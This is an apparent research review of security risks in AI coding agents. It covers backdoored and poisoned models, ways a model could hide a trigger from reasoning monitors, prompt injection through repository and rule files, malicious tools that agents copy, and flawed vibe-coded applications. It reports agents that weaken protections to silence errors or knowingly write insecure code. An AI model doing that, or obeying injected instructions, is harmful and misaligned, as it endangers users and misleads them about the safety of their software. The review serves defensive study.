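Researchers tested two kinds of trigger on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The first was a rare sequence of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The second was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type without thinking. After all the clean training, the 4B model produced the hidden command in 50.9% of responses with the path trigger and 1.8% with the rare sequence. Over 32 attempts at each request, it produced the command at least once for 92.7% of requests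 with the path trigger and 10.5% with the rare sequence.

The rare trigger's successes were concentrated in a few requests. In 32 attempts, 10.5% of requests produced the payload at least once. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% would have done so.

The path trigger's higher rate may be partly due to the type of request used to test it. All of its test requests involved setting something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural step, but the researchers had removed such requests from the tests of the rare trigger. They checked for false triggers on other kinds of command-line task, but did not report testing the same setup requests with a different path.

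| | Syros and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | All the fine-tuning and the published model | A small part of the web text used for pretraining |
| Highest share of poison | At most a third of the fine-tuning data | 0.1% of the pretraining data |
| Test | Several steps in a real project | A single response |
| Success with a 4B model | 84.4% to 94.8% with a rare trigger | 1.8% with a rare trigger, 50.9% with a path |

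With a rare trigger, the success rate was therefore about 50 times as high when the attacker controlled the fine-tuning. This comparison is rough because the two tests differ in many ways. Hu and colleagues also counted any response containing the command as a success, without running the command, although a second model judged that nearly all of the sampled commands would have worked.

A share of 0.1% is also a large number of documents. In the same corpus, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005%, so 0.1% would be about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the 4B model issued the payload at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of requests. With 250 documents, which was enough to make models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor failed in all five runs.

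Poisoned web text can therefore give an agent a hidden command, but so far this has taken many documents. With the path trigger and 32 attempts, the success rate rose steadily with model size, from 13.1% of requests in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that size. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether the same method could teach a model to write a different vulnerability for each project, which is harder than repeating a fixed command.

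### What a defender can read or remove

A model's visible reasoning could expose the *Kerkoporta* backdoor. In the poisoned examples, the model first wrote that it had noticed the trigger and would issue the payload. When Syros and colleagues removed these statements from the examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. A monitor that reads the reasoning before the harness executes each tool call might therefore stop the attack. Saved reasoning could also help investigators trace the harmful command to the trigger.

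This may not protect users for long. On familiar tasks, the 9B model trained without the statements still ran the payload in 60.9% of trials, compared with 1.6% for the 4B model. Larger models may be able to learn the backdoor without mentioning it. Severi and colleagues trained a model in stages to produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless, and Syros and colleagues suggest that an attacker could adapt this method to *Kerkoporta*.

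Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a two-step method on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. They hoped this would also remove the original backdoor.

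Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the others, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs in which the researchers had trained the model simply to continue with the user's task. The same was true in 14 of 18 runs in which they had trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action.

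Wang and colleagues had found that ordinary clean training barely affected their backdoors. The method of Huang and colleagues may work better because it trains the model on a trigger followed by harmless behaviour, which ordinary training data doesn't contain. It was less effective on models with two to four backdoors, where the first step erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues did not test it on *Kerkoporta*, which appeared later. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger would also struggle to tell whether the cleaning had worked.

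## Can clean models pick up poison from the code they read?

A coding agent can run or write an attacker's code even if nobody has tampered with its training. A file in the project may contain an instruction that the agent follows, or harmful code that it runs or copies.

### Hidden instructions and hostile test files

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to explain what a codebase does. The repository contained a hidden instruction to run a script first, supposedly to check that the workspace was set up correctly. The script only printed two markers to prove that it had run, but a real attacker could put anything in it.

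Attackers can also plant instructions in rule files such as AGENTS.md. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tests injections that make an agent import a malicious package into the code it writes. In one attack on a Qwen model, 24.6% of attempts produced code that imported the package, but only 13.2% produced code that also ran and used it, so counting imports alone would overstate how often the attack works.

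Other attacks contain no instruction to the agent. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put code that steals a secret into the configuration and test files of 20 real repositories, then gave coding agents ordinary jobs. Across 1,920 runs of Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs where the job was to run the tests, 24.9% where it was to install and build the project, 14.8% where it was to add a feature and 8.6% where it was to fix a bug. The last two rates were probably lower because the agent was less likely to execute the poisoned file. The theft succeeded less often with Claude Code and another agent, OpenCode, but running tests was the riskiest job for them too.

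A person who ran the same tests would also have lost the secret, as with the setup script in the 0DIN demonstration. The agent had a chance to notice the malicious code before running it. Security rules made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce thefts, because the warning often came after the code had run. Very short, vague requests were somewhat safer. Zhu and colleagues explain this in two conflicting ways, saying both that the agent did less and that it explored the project more thoroughly.

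### How often injections work against leading agents

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker that improves its injections by trial and error. It trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts on each scenario against the newer ones. A second version trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on. "Probes" are an extra check for injected instructions in tool results before the model acts on them.

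| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, since a real attacker doesn't know the victim's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

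The results are very different when the attacks are fixed in advance. Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of 1,804 injections from public competitions, covering office tools and computer control as well as coding (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and 24% to 53% for most others.

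Another of Anthropic's safeguards affected the coding results. When a classifier flags a request as possible dangerous hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. Attacks succeeded only in those requests, not in any of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 alone would be safe, because the requests that weren't flagged may have contained milder attacks.

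Measured attack success rates have both risen and fallen over the past year. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. In June, the rate for Fable 5 in coding was 0.41%, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). By September, Anthropic's figures for the same model were 9.70% and 86.87%.

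The rise to 9.70% between June and September probably doesn't mean Fable 5 became weaker. Anthropic began counting answers from the older fallback model, Opus 4.8, and Gray Swan built a better attacker. The fallback may not explain the whole rise, since Digital Applied gives Opus 4.8 a June rate of only 2.09%. Leading models have become better at resisting known attacks, but a low score can rise sharply once someone trains a stronger attacker.

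Two later results are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figure for its model, which implies that about 2.9% of injections in outside content succeeded. The tests differ, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's results.

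### Agents that copy an attacker's code

Some coding agents keep a library of the small programs they write, to use as examples in later tasks. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *EVOMAL* that such an agent can copy malicious code into its own library. The attacker only needs to publish a few tools in a shared collection that the agent uses, and needs no access to the model, its instructions or its tasks.

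The researchers added eight malicious tools to a library of 232 ordinary ones. Each looked like a helper for a common job, such as running tests, but also sent the machine's environment variables to the attacker's server. The harness found the five tools whose descriptions best matched each task and showed the model their source code. The model then wrote a new tool, which the harness saved. The model could not call the retrieved tools directly, so the harmful code ran only if the model copied it into the new tool.

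The agent self-poisoning rate is the share of tasks in which the agent writes and saves a tool that reproduces the planted code. It is the product of two probabilities:

self-poisoning rate = Pr(a planted tool is retrieved) × Pr(the model copies it | retrieved).

The harness retrieved a planted tool in 78.4% of tasks for each of the six models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the tool in 53.3% of those tasks, or 41.8% of all tasks, which was the highest overall rate. The lowest was 20.3%. The other five models were Qwen3-Coder-Next, Gemma 4, Devstral Small 2, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. All six have publicly available weights, so the experiment doesn't show how often the leading closed models would copy the code.

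Wu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the planted code contributed, using DeepSeek.

| Planted code | Self-poisoning rate |
|---|---|
| Payload only | 11.1% |
| Plus a comment saying to copy the block verbatim | 22.2% |
| Plus a wrapper that runs the payload with the tool's main function | 28.8% |
| Plus a line that runs the payload when the file loads | 41.8% |

So only the 41.8% version includes a written instruction. The model can copy without one because it uses the retrieved tools as templates. If every example contains a function that reports to a server, the model may treat that function as a normal part of a tool and include it in the new one. More forceful wording in the comment did not help the attack and sometimes made it less effective.

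The 11.1% figure is less certain than the 41.8%. On 15 tasks involving a Python testing program, DeepSeek scored 60% in a control from which the researchers had removed the payload and the code that helped it spread, so the measure must also include some harmless copying. In the full attack, nearly every copied tool contacted the attacker's server, so most of those copies were harmful.

The setup also favoured the attack because the researchers always asked for a reusable tool and chose 153 tasks that involved programming tools. Across all 500 tasks in the collection, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%.

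### A feedback loop without retraining

Each copied tool goes into the library, where the agent may retrieve it for a later task and copy it again. Wu and colleagues simulated five rounds of this. In each round, they replaced half of the tools they hadn't planted with tools the agent had written. In one version, they also deleted the eight planted tools after the first round. Qwen3's self-poisoning rate still reached 68% by the fifth round, because the agent was copying its own earlier tools.

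Three of the six models kept reproducing the malicious code after the deletion. DeepSeek stopped, although it had copied the most at first. The harness no longer retrieved DeepSeek's tools for new tasks because they were too specific, but it kept retrieving the general tools that Qwen3 wrote.

Wu and colleagues describe the spread with a formula like those used for epidemics. The average number of new infected tools that each infected tool produces in a round is

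ρ = c · q · φ,

where c is the chance that the model copies the tool once retrieved, q is the average number of retrievals per round, and φ is the share of new tools that remain in the library. If ρ is above 1, the infection tends to grow, and if it is below 1, it eventually dies out. The formula wrongly predicted that the infection would persist with DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues think its infected tools were competing with one another to match the same few tasks.

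The model's weights never change in this loop, so reinstalling the model would not help. Someone has to clean the library, and searching it for the attacker's original tools isn't enough. A blocklist of all their names caught none of 275 infected copies, because the agent had given its tools new names. A four-line instruction telling the model not to reproduce such blocks worked much better, cutting the self-poisoning rate to 6.7% or less in every test.

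An ordinary project could work like such a library, since Sun and colleagues found that agents often repeat insecure code already in the project. They did not test whether the flaws keep spreading after someone fixes the original code.

### Prompts tailored to one model

*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the user's prompt instead of the project's files. The attacker either runs a service that offers to improve people's prompts or intercepts the prompt on its way to the model.

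The attacker first asks the target model to generate a trigger, such as a code comment made of rare words. The attacker then writes a new prompt containing an example with the trigger, an example without it, and the user's original task with the trigger added. The attacker also tells the model what to do when the trigger is present and not to mention it. In one version, the model writes a program that installs a harmful package that sends the contents of the user's folder to the attacker.

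The table shows how often the models wrote the harmful code on 175 programming problems, averaged over several kinds of trigger.

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 80.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 34.5% |

The paper's headline success rate of 99.34% comes from multiple-choice questions about code, where the attack only had to make the model choose a wrong answer.

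Chua and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it depends on explicit instructions in the prompt. An attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt also has little need for a trigger, because they could ask for the harmful package directly. The results show that capable models will often add harmful code when the user's message seems to request it. They provide little evidence about whether the same text would work in a repository file, which is a less trustworthy source of instructions.

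### How this compares with a trained-in backdoor

The experiments used different models and tasks, so their success rates can't be used to determine which kind of attack is more dangerous, but the experiments do show what each kind requires from the attacker and the defender.

| | Malicious content in a repository | Backdoor trained into a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Anything the agent will read | The training data or a published copy of the model |
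| Cost | As little as one text file | From a single graphics processor to hundreds of thousands of web documents |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the content and any copies the agent made | As long as people use the model, and possibly through further training |
| Who can remove it | The project's maintainers or the user | The model's developer, or a user who retrains or replaces the model |

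The lower backdoor cost comes from *Kerkoporta*, and the higher one comes from Hu and colleagues' test of poisoned web text. Finding a reliable injection can also take a lot of work, as it did for Gray Swan's attacker before its attacks succeeded against the newest models.

### Does poisoned training still matter?

One could argue that run-time attacks are so much easier that poisoned training data hardly matters. An injection can work within minutes, even on a closed model the attacker can't modify. An attacker who plants training data may wait months for a developer to collect it, and may never find out whether anyone did. The real attacks on coding agents described earlier fit this argument.

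A poisoned model reaches all its users at once, but the backdoor acts only for those whose work contains the trigger. If n people use the model, a fraction t of them encounter the trigger, and the payload then succeeds with probability s, the expected number of victims is n × t × s. For example, if 1% of 10,000 users encounter the trigger and the payload succeeds 90% of the time, the expected number is 90.

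A file in a popular project can reach many agents too. Injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 at a rate of 0.1% on the fixed benchmark and 56.87% with the stronger attacker. If 10,000 agents read a malicious file, the lower rate would mean about 10 hijacked agents and the higher rate nearly 5,700. Nobody knows which rate is closer to what a real attacker would achieve, so the reply doesn't show that a poisoned model would always have more victims.

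Attackers can use poisoned models against people they can't reach with injections, which is a stronger reason to worry about these models. A bank might let its agent read only its private code, which leaves an outsider nowhere to hide an instruction. But if the bank has downloaded a backdoored model, the formatting style of its code could still trigger the backdoor, as in *Poison with Style*. Better defences against injection would also give attackers more reason to try poisoning models.

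## What happens when the person building the software cannot read the code?

People who build software by describing it to a coding agent can't spot a bad line if they can't read the code. Applications written almost entirely by agents are already insecure without an attacker's help. One audit found exploitable flaws in 182 of 200 such applications that were live on the internet. A planted vulnerability would reach users just as easily, though there seems to be no documented case of one.

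### Choosing not to read and being unable to

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. In the post, quoted by Willison (2025), he described accepting every change without reading it, pasting error messages back without comment, and letting the code grow beyond what he could easily follow. The term now generally means building software by describing it to a model and accepting the code unread.

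Karpathy can read code and was choosing not to. A month later, replying to an article by Willison, he said he rarely went that far in practice and more often still looked at the code. He and Willison can go back to reading the code when a project starts to matter, but people who have never programmed can't, and they may not know when the code needs reading. For example, they might not realize that a page collecting customers' addresses needs a rule about who can see those addresses.

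Many people may be building software whose code they cannot read. Lovable, a platform where users create web applications by chatting with an agent, reported more than eight million users in early 2026 and over 100,000 new applications a day. The company's figures don't show how many of its users can program.

### An audit of 200 live applications

The most thorough evidence comes from Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for traces left by two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, such as a settings folder or a line naming Lovable as the author. They found 74,800 repositories and kept 38,078 after removing tutorials, very small or very large projects, and projects with little documentation.

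A project counted as vibe-coded if its first commit came from an agent and agents produced at least 90% of its commits and at least 90% of its lines. The researchers identified agents' commits by the signatures the tools leave in a project's history. In all, 9,041 applications qualified, and 96% of them were web applications.

The 90% rule shows who wrote the code, but not whether anyone read it. The median application had 8,254 lines and took 8.4 days from first commit to last, so a programmer could have read it all in that time at about 1,000 lines a day. Deng and colleagues think careful review was unlikely in such short periods of work. That is plausible, but the repositories don't show whether the people behind them could program.

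The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications that were live and open to the public. Two coding agents, each using two sets of security instructions, audited every application. Their 800 reports contained 11,150 possible flaws. Merging the many duplicates and dropping flaws that an agent had not introduced left 2,125.

Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach the weak point and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. It confirmed 1,287 flaws. Two of the researchers independently checked each one, and the final count was the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

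The audit probably missed few flaws. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found no flaws that the audit had missed. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application.

Deng and colleagues rated 65.8% of the flaws high or critical in severity. The vulnerable applications had a median of six flaws each. The table shows the most common kinds.

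| Kind of flaw | Number found | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% |
| All other kinds | 252 | – |

Broken access control lets people see or change data they have no right to. One healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information this way. Another flaw in an audited application let an attacker run commands on its server and take full control of it.

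The study had no comparison group of similar applications written by people, so it shows that these applications are insecure, but not that vibe coding made them worse than a beginner's hand-written website. Deng and colleagues also list industry figures, in which each kind of flaw affects under 6% of applications, but they warn that these can't be compared directly with their own because the methods differed.

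A smaller study by the security company Xint found a different mix of flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, Xint had AI build new applications and rework an old one, then scanned them and found 434 exploitable flaws. The most common were missing limits on how much of a server's resources a visitor could use. Injection flaws hardly appeared, which Xint attributes to better models. However, Xint scanned each application for only 30 minutes, and it sells automated security testing.

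### Why the agents wrote insecure code

Two of the researchers traced the origin of each flaw by reading the code, its history and any comments. More than half of the flaws (658) broke a security rule that the user never mentioned, such as a requirement that the server check a visitor's permissions. An experienced developer would expect to need these rules, but someone who can't program has little reason to ask for them, and the application appears to work without them.

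Other flaws came from unfinished or careless work. Forgotten tasks accounted for 50 of them. In one application, the agent left a comment saying that it should add password verification later and "for now" logged people in without it, but nobody added the check. Another 100 flaws appeared when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening a protection, such as by adding a second login with a fixed password to get around a login problem.

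Users caused a few flaws directly. In one project, the agent followed a user's instructions to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that the key could safely go into public code.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether better tools or instructions would have helped. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each case three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. The table shows how often the flaw came back under seven of the conditions.

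| Change from the baseline | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code, which takes no expertise, more than halved the rate. The detailed technical prompt did worst, apparently because the agent followed the specification literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. These rates apply only to situations where an agent had already made the mistake once, so they don't show how often agents write insecure code in general.

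In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent recognised the risk and produced the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code. A programmer might act on the comment, but a user who never opens the file won't see it.

### Veracode's tests of the models themselves

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has tested models on the same kind of short task since 2025. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. The best of the 11 new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time.

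Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes a test of 80 tasks. Each can be completed with secure or insecure code, and the test records which the model writes. Most code never involves such a choice, so a 56% pass rate doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the company gave the models no security instructions and tested them without the tools, safeguards or human review that might surround an agent.

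An October update raised the average to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%, one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year before. Veracode (2026) nevertheless presented 73% as a new record, up from 68%.

The average may not have improved much either. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that the October test covered 18 models, up from 11 in July, so newer and stronger models could account for part of the rise. The pass rates for the four kinds of flaw also average only 50.4%, and Veracode doesn't explain how it calculated 62%.

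| Kind of flaw | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Log injection lets an attacker write false entries into a program's records. To prevent it, a model has to follow a visitor's input through the whole program, whereas it can often avoid SQL injection by using one standard pattern. Veracode's tests leave out broken access control, the most common problem in the audit by Deng and colleagues, so a model could pass all of them and still build an application that shows each customer everyone else's data.

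### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

For May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, the latest period covered, *Vibe Security Radar* from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab lists 78 publicly reported vulnerabilities that the lab could trace to AI-written code, and rates 43 of them high or critical. The monthly number rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

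The lab starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability, uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced it, and looks there for an AI tool's signature. Language models then check whether the AI-written code really caused the problem. This method misses any project whose developers removed the signatures. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, which appears to be largely vibe-coded. It has more than 300 security advisories, but only about 20 show clear signs of AI. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao estimated that the true number was five to 10 times the number detected. For the 78 cases, that would mean about 400 to 800.

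Despite the tracker's name, many of the people who introduced these vulnerabilities can certainly read code. One entry, for example, is in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in small devices. Public advisories mostly cover software that other people install, so a shop's booking page built on Lovable would rarely appear in the count even if it leaked every customer's details. The tracker is better evidence about programmers who use AI than about people who can't program.

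### How Moltbook exposed its users

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code and that AI had built it from his idea of the architecture. On January 31, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its entire database, as they describe in *Hacking Moltbook*.

The site stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. Within minutes, the researchers found the database key in the code that Moltbook's pages sent to every visitor's browser. This is normal, since Supabase designed that key to be public. A feature called Row Level Security protects the data with rules about which rows of a table each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave anyone access to all the data in the database.

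The database held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million tokens that would let an attacker take over agents' accounts. Some of the conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. The researchers could also edit any post. Since thousands of agents read the posts, an attacker could have used them to deliver prompt injections to agents whose owners had never worked on Moltbook's code.

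Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and the Moltbook team made its first fix 83 minutes later. The researchers then found they could still change posts and read more tables. The team made the final fix at 01:00, after four rounds of repairs. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same problem independently, so an attacker could have found it too.

Reading the code might not have prevented this. The line containing the key was harmless in itself, and the flaw was that the database the code connected to lacked rules. A reader would have had to know about Row Level Security and check for it. It is also unclear whether the founder could have read the code. The same mistake had happened before on sites built with Lovable. A 2025 entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, rated 9.3 out of 10, covers Lovable sites whose databases had inadequate row-level rules.

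### What a planted flaw would add

All of these flaws appear to be accidents. Deng and colleagues, Georgia Tech and Wiz report no case in which an attacker tampered with a model to plant one, but their methods could not have distinguished a planted flaw from an accidental one. If a backdoor had made an agent leave out a permission check, Deng and colleagues would most likely have put the flaw in their category for security rules that the user never mentioned.

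The studies show that very insecure code can go from an agent to the public without anyone stopping it. It follows fairly directly that a planted flaw could too, but it is less clear whether attackers would bother to plant one. If 91% of applications already have an exploitable flaw, an attacker can usually just look for that flaw instead.

An attacker who planted a flaw would also know exactly what to search for, and could attack every application containing it with one automated tool. The benefit would depend partly on the kind of flaw. In Veracode's October test, models chose weak cryptography only about 13% of the time, so a backdoor that always produced ECB mode could make that mistake nearly eight times as common. Models already fail the log injection tasks 87% of the time, so a backdoor could not make that flaw much more common.

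Even an unreliable backdoor could be worthwhile to an attacker because there are so many applications. If 11% of Lovable's 100,000 new applications a day went live, as in the GitHub sample, that would be 11,000. A flaw planted in 1% of them would put 110 more vulnerable applications online each day. The true figure could be much lower, because people who publish their code on GitHub may be more likely to finish and launch what they build.

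An attacker would first have to get a poisoned model to people who can't read code. The strongest backdoor experiments, such as *Poison with Style* and *Kerkoporta*, relied on victims downloading one, but people who can't program are more likely to use whichever model their platform provides. That makes them safer from malicious downloads. If the platform itself adopted a tampered model to save money, though, all its users would get it at once and few could tell.

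### Could safe defaults protect people better than reading would?

One answer is that platforms should protect these users, who cannot protect themselves by reading the code. A safe default protects even users who don't know the setting exists. Wiz argues that AI assistants could turn on Row Level Security whenever they create a Supabase database, and that hosting platforms could check for exposed credentials before an application goes live. Lovable already offers a security scan that uses language models to find problems and can fix them automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025).

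This argument is convincing for some flaws. Row-level rules that were on by default would probably have kept Moltbook's data private, whereas a programmer reading the site's code could easily have missed the problem. Human reviewers also do badly on subtle flaws. In *Less is More*, 26 of 33 reviewers without security instructions missed the weak password algorithm, so a platform that blocked that algorithm would have done better than most of them. Safe defaults may also have helped models. Vonk attributes the small gain on cross-site scripting to web frameworks that make text safe automatically, which gives models more good examples to copy.

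Defaults help less when the right rule depends on the application. A platform can block all access to a table until someone writes a rule, but it can't determine whether a clinic's receptionist should see test results. The agent usually writes that rule, and the user can't read it. The user can still test it by logging in as a receptionist and checking what appears. But this covers only the cases they think of, and an attacker can send requests that no button on the page would send.

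Agents can also undo default protections. Deng and colleagues traced 100 flaws to careless repairs, in which an agent weakened a protection to make an error go away. This looks like success to the user because the application starts working.

A default that the agent can't change works equally well against accidents and attacks. The same weakness matters for planted flaws because a poisoned model that can change the default could switch the protection off and tell the user that the feature is finished. Asking for secure code may not help. The request for production-ready code worked well on ordinary models, but similar instructions hardly affected the poisoned model in *Poison with Style*. Users who can't read code would be safer if the platform enforced the most important protections outside the agent's control. They would also be safer if it asked for approval before letting anyone remove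 those protections, in plain language such as "anyone on the internet will be able to read your customer list".

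## How much model-written code enters public repositories, and how flawed is it?

About 5% of developers' commits to public GitHub repositories in March 2026 carried a marker showing that an AI tool had helped write them. Many tools leave no marker, so the true share is higher, but estimates of it vary widely. Model-written code doesn't look clearly worse than what people write. It may still be riskier as a whole, because a few models write so much of it that the same mistake can appear in many unrelated projects.

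### Commits that carry a marker

Claude Code and some other agents name themselves as co-author in the commit message unless the user turns this off. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* quotes developer Paul Kinlan's figures on Claude Code's share of public commits. In the week of September 29, 2025, Claude Code accounted for 180,000 commits, or 0.7% of the total. By the week of March 16, 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million, or 4.5%, and all AI tools together accounted for about 5%.

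Over the same period, total public commits rose from 27.7 million to 57.8 million a week. Claude Code's known commits account for only 8% of that increase. Unmarked AI work may account for some of the rest.

The share also rose in software that many other programs depend on. In 5,682 GitHub repositories behind widely used packages, 0.48% of commits had an AI marker in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the growth came from commits in which a person credited an AI tool as a helper, which doesn't show whether that person read the code. Commits under an agent's own name made up about 0.4% in both months, with a peak of 1.33% in between.

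The measured share of commits with AI markers depends more on the choice of projects than on the choice of markers. The analyst firm RedMonk looked for two kinds of AI marker in about 24,000 commits to 15 large infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and found them on less than 1%. In the package repositories, the same two kinds appear on 3.57% of commits from the same months, and adding two more kinds raises this only to 4.13%.

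| What the estimate covers | Date | Share with AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to 15 large infrastructure projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| All public GitHub commits | March 2026 | About 5% |
| Commits to repositories behind widely used packages | July 2026 | 5.32% |
| Public pull requests in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Python functions by US developers, judged by style | December 2024 | 30.1% |
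| GitHub projects created after August 2025 | April 2026 | 72% to 76% |

The pull request figure comes from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a market research report. In late November, Amplifying also sampled 1,990 recent pull requests in all languages and found agent markers on only 17.8%. Both figures may be unreliable, because some of Amplifying's data look broken. Its count for Google's agent Jules falls from 13,700 pull requests a week in December 2025 to nine, although Amplifying still describes Jules as growing.

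The last row counts projects, so a single marked commit or settings file is enough for a project to be included. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 established projects and estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% had adopted one by February 2026. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), covers projects that began after August 2025 and finds much higher adoption. About 41% of the new projects that had adopted agents had AI markers on more than a fifth of their commits, roughly twice the share among older adopters. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so they aren't typical of software in general.

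### What the markers miss

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories in several ways and compared the results. They found 28,154 Claude Code commits up to late 2025 by searching for its own account. When they also searched for the messages it leaves in other people's commits, the total rose to 850,157, so the account search alone had found 3.3% of them. For the coding tool Cursor, they found settings files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable commits.

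Counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects where commits reveal Claude Code, but nearly every project that uses Codex is missed if only commits are counted.

Even this census is far from complete. It includes 886,122 Claude Code commits in data up to April 2026, about a third of what Kinlan counted in one week of March. The census leaves out copied projects, which may explain part of the gap, but the archive probably also lacks many new repositories.

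### Judging code by its style

A classifier can detect AI-written code that isn't labeled as such. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one to distinguish human-written Python functions from AI-written versions of them. To create the AI versions, they took functions that people had written, mostly in 2018, had one language model describe each in English, and had a second model write a new function from the description.

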